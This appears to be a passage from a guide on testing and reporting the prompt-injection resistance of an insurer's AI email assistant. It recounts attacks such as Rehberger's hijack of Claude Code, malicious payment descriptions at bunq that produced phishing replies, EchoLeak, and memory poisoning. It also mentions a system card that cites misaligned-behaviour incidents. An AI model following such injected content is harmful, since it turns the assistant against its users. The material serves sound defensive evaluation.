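When Anthropic published the auto mode results, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, said he would love to believe them but wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code on the user's computer with auto mode on. The model was Claude Opus 5, one of the three that had withstood all 720 attempts. Rehberger tried three variants of the attack five times each, and between 60% and 80% of attempts succeeded, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

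A handful of attempts can be enough to show that a system is badly vulnerable. If an attack succeeds in three of five attempts, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that it works at least 19% of the time.

The 72 scenarios tested whether hidden instructions could take over the agent. In Rehberger's attack, the attacker arranged the agent's surroundings so that its own reasonable steps led to harm. In an update to a later post, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The tests may have measured hijacking accurately, but they did not cover this kind of attack.

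They also missed a failure of resilience. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. The insurer should test whether its own safeguards could likewise prevent the assistant or its engineers from containing an attack.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. By his paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". Anthropic had also said in its August announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk. A buyer who needs a guarantee should therefore ask for one explicitly rather than infer it from a row of zeros in the test results.

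*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a case closer to the insurer's. Their security firm found a flaw at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 with malicious text in the payment description. When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the text and could present a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app. The firm sells this kind of protection, so it has a reason to publicise the case, but the weakness is easy to recognise. A test that put attacks only in the customer's messages would have missed it, and so would a scorer that looked only for data leaving the bank, because the harm was in the reply. The insurer's claims notes could carry an attack in the same way.

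Cross reports that the 2025 EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, could let an attacker take data without any action by the user. Testers can't find such a flaw if every scenario begins with someone opening a suspicious message. The insurer's assistant reads its mail with nobody watching, so its test scenarios shouldn't depend on a person making a mistake.

### What an honest report contains

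The insurer could truthfully announce that its assistant "blocked 99.95% of attacks". It could equally announce that attackers broke one scenario in 60. Most readers would draw opposite conclusions from these two sentences, so the first page of the report should contain the counts, the limit and the decision together. It might read:

> The assistant did not meet the limit for sending customer records without approval. In 6,000 attempts, attackers who knew its standing instructions obtained a record three times, all in the same one of 60 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.13%, above the limit of 0.0513%. The attempts were probably not independent, so the rate could be higher still. The testers did not examine the vendor's servers, look for a backdoor in the model or allow more than 100 tries per scenario. These results apply only to the version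 named below.

The pages behind it should give a sceptical reader enough detail to redo the work: the counts for each scenario, the full configuration, the software the attackers used and the hours they spent, the signed thresholds with any later changes, and every crashed or discarded run with the reason. When evaluators refine a test as they go, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether a scoring rule was changed to fix an error or to get a preferred result.

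Under Measure 1.1 of its framework, NIST also expects organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. People may be tempted to shorten this list, because each item looks like work that somebody failed to do. The test lead should write the list and also record any disagreements among the testers and any near misses, such as a hijacked assistant that only the mail gateway stopped. The system owner shouldn't be able to edit any of these records.

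When a report goes to another company, its reader may expect more certainty than the tests can provide. NIST says in its outline that setting expectations is especially critical in that case. The insurer should therefore state in the report what a partner should not conclude from it. It should also keep the texts of the successful attacks in a restricted annex, because they would help a fraudster more than a partner.

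### When the score becomes the target

In its draft TEVV-Athlon framework, NIST applies Goodhart's law to AI evaluation. According to Marks, NIST warns that a system optimised for a particular benchmark may do less well in the real world, and recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world testing.

Public tests for hijacking may already have this problem. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, meaning that they do so well that the scores no longer show much. The models may have become much harder to attack, or developers may have trained them on attacks like those in the tests. Both are probably true, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. Newer tests reveal weaknesses that older ones miss. The security vendor PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is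 the only one known to have recorded successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The vendor has an interest in saying so, but a buyer who had seen only results with no successful attacks on that model should at least want to know what the new attacks were.

At the insurer, a target can distort the work even if nobody cheats. If the developers' bonus depends on the leak rate, they will tend to tighten the email filter until it blocks emails from honest customers. If the testers are judged by how many tests they complete, they will favour short scenarios that software can score. The International Network similarly says that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

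The same objection applies to the insurer's own threshold, since 0.0513% is also a target, but the insurer can make it hard to meet except by improving the assistant. Besides keeping some scenarios from the developers, it should include attacks in each run that did not exist at the last one, and apply the limit on wrongly blocked emails alongside this threshold. Nobody's pay should depend on either number. NIST's programme for testing models on hidden data follows the same principle, but it will start with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so the insurer can't yet use it for an email assistant.

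### When to test again

NIST describes evaluation results as time-bound, and more so for AI because the environment around a system can change even when the system does not. The insurer should decide in advance which events trigger a new test, to avoid debating whether to retest each time.

| Event | What the insurer repeats |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or a new standby model | All attack tests, the test of legitimate use and the resilience tests |
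| A new tool, permission or source of data | Inspection of access rights, and attacks on new scenarios that use the addition |
| A change to the standing instructions or email filter | The attack tests and the test of legitimate use |
| A newly published kind of attack | Scenarios based on it, at every entry point it could use |
| An incident at the insurer or a similar company | The incident itself, then the same attack in other scenarios |
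| More attack emails than the insurer assumed | The threshold calculation, and more tests if the old bound no longer meets the limit |
| Six months without any of these | A smaller run with new attacks |

The first trigger is the most expensive, and a vendor may release several models a year. The insurer can stay on a tested version for as long as the vendor supports it, and automate the scenarios so that a rerun takes days. It shouldn't assume that a newer model is safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on the company's standard safety evaluations compared with the previous model. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A change like this in a supplier's risk assessment is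 a good reason for the insurer to review its own assumptions, even if it keeps using the same model.

New attacks appear too often for the insurer to rerun every test each time. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack poisoned an agent's memory. If the insurer's assistant keeps no memory between emails, an engineer can record that and skip the retest. The plan should name the person who follows news of attacks and makes that judgement.

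After an incident, the insurer should first recreate what happened. According to EPIC, a US privacy organisation, NIST's companion to its framework suggests testing a system under conditions like those of past known incidents. The insurer can also use incidents from other organisations. After reading about bunq, for example, it could put malicious text into a payment reference and see what its assistant does.

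Monitoring also tests the assumed rate of 1,000 attack emails a year, which no attack test can check. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to hijack AI agents, so the number could rise quickly. If attacks arrived independently at the assumed rate, the insurer would see 100 or more in only about one month in 25. Real attacks come in waves, so one month that high proves little, but two or three in a row should prompt a new calculation.

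The insurer will undercount attacks because it can count only those it recognises. Suppose the email filter recognised 80% of the attack emails in the tests and counts 1,600 in its first six months of live use. The true number is then about 2,000, or 4,000 a year, and probably more if real attackers are better than the testers at getting past the filter. At that rate, the limit for full release falls from 0.0513% to 0.0128%, and the limit for the restricted version from 0.513% to 0.128%. The first run's upper bound was 0.129%, so that result would no longer justify releasing even the restricted version.
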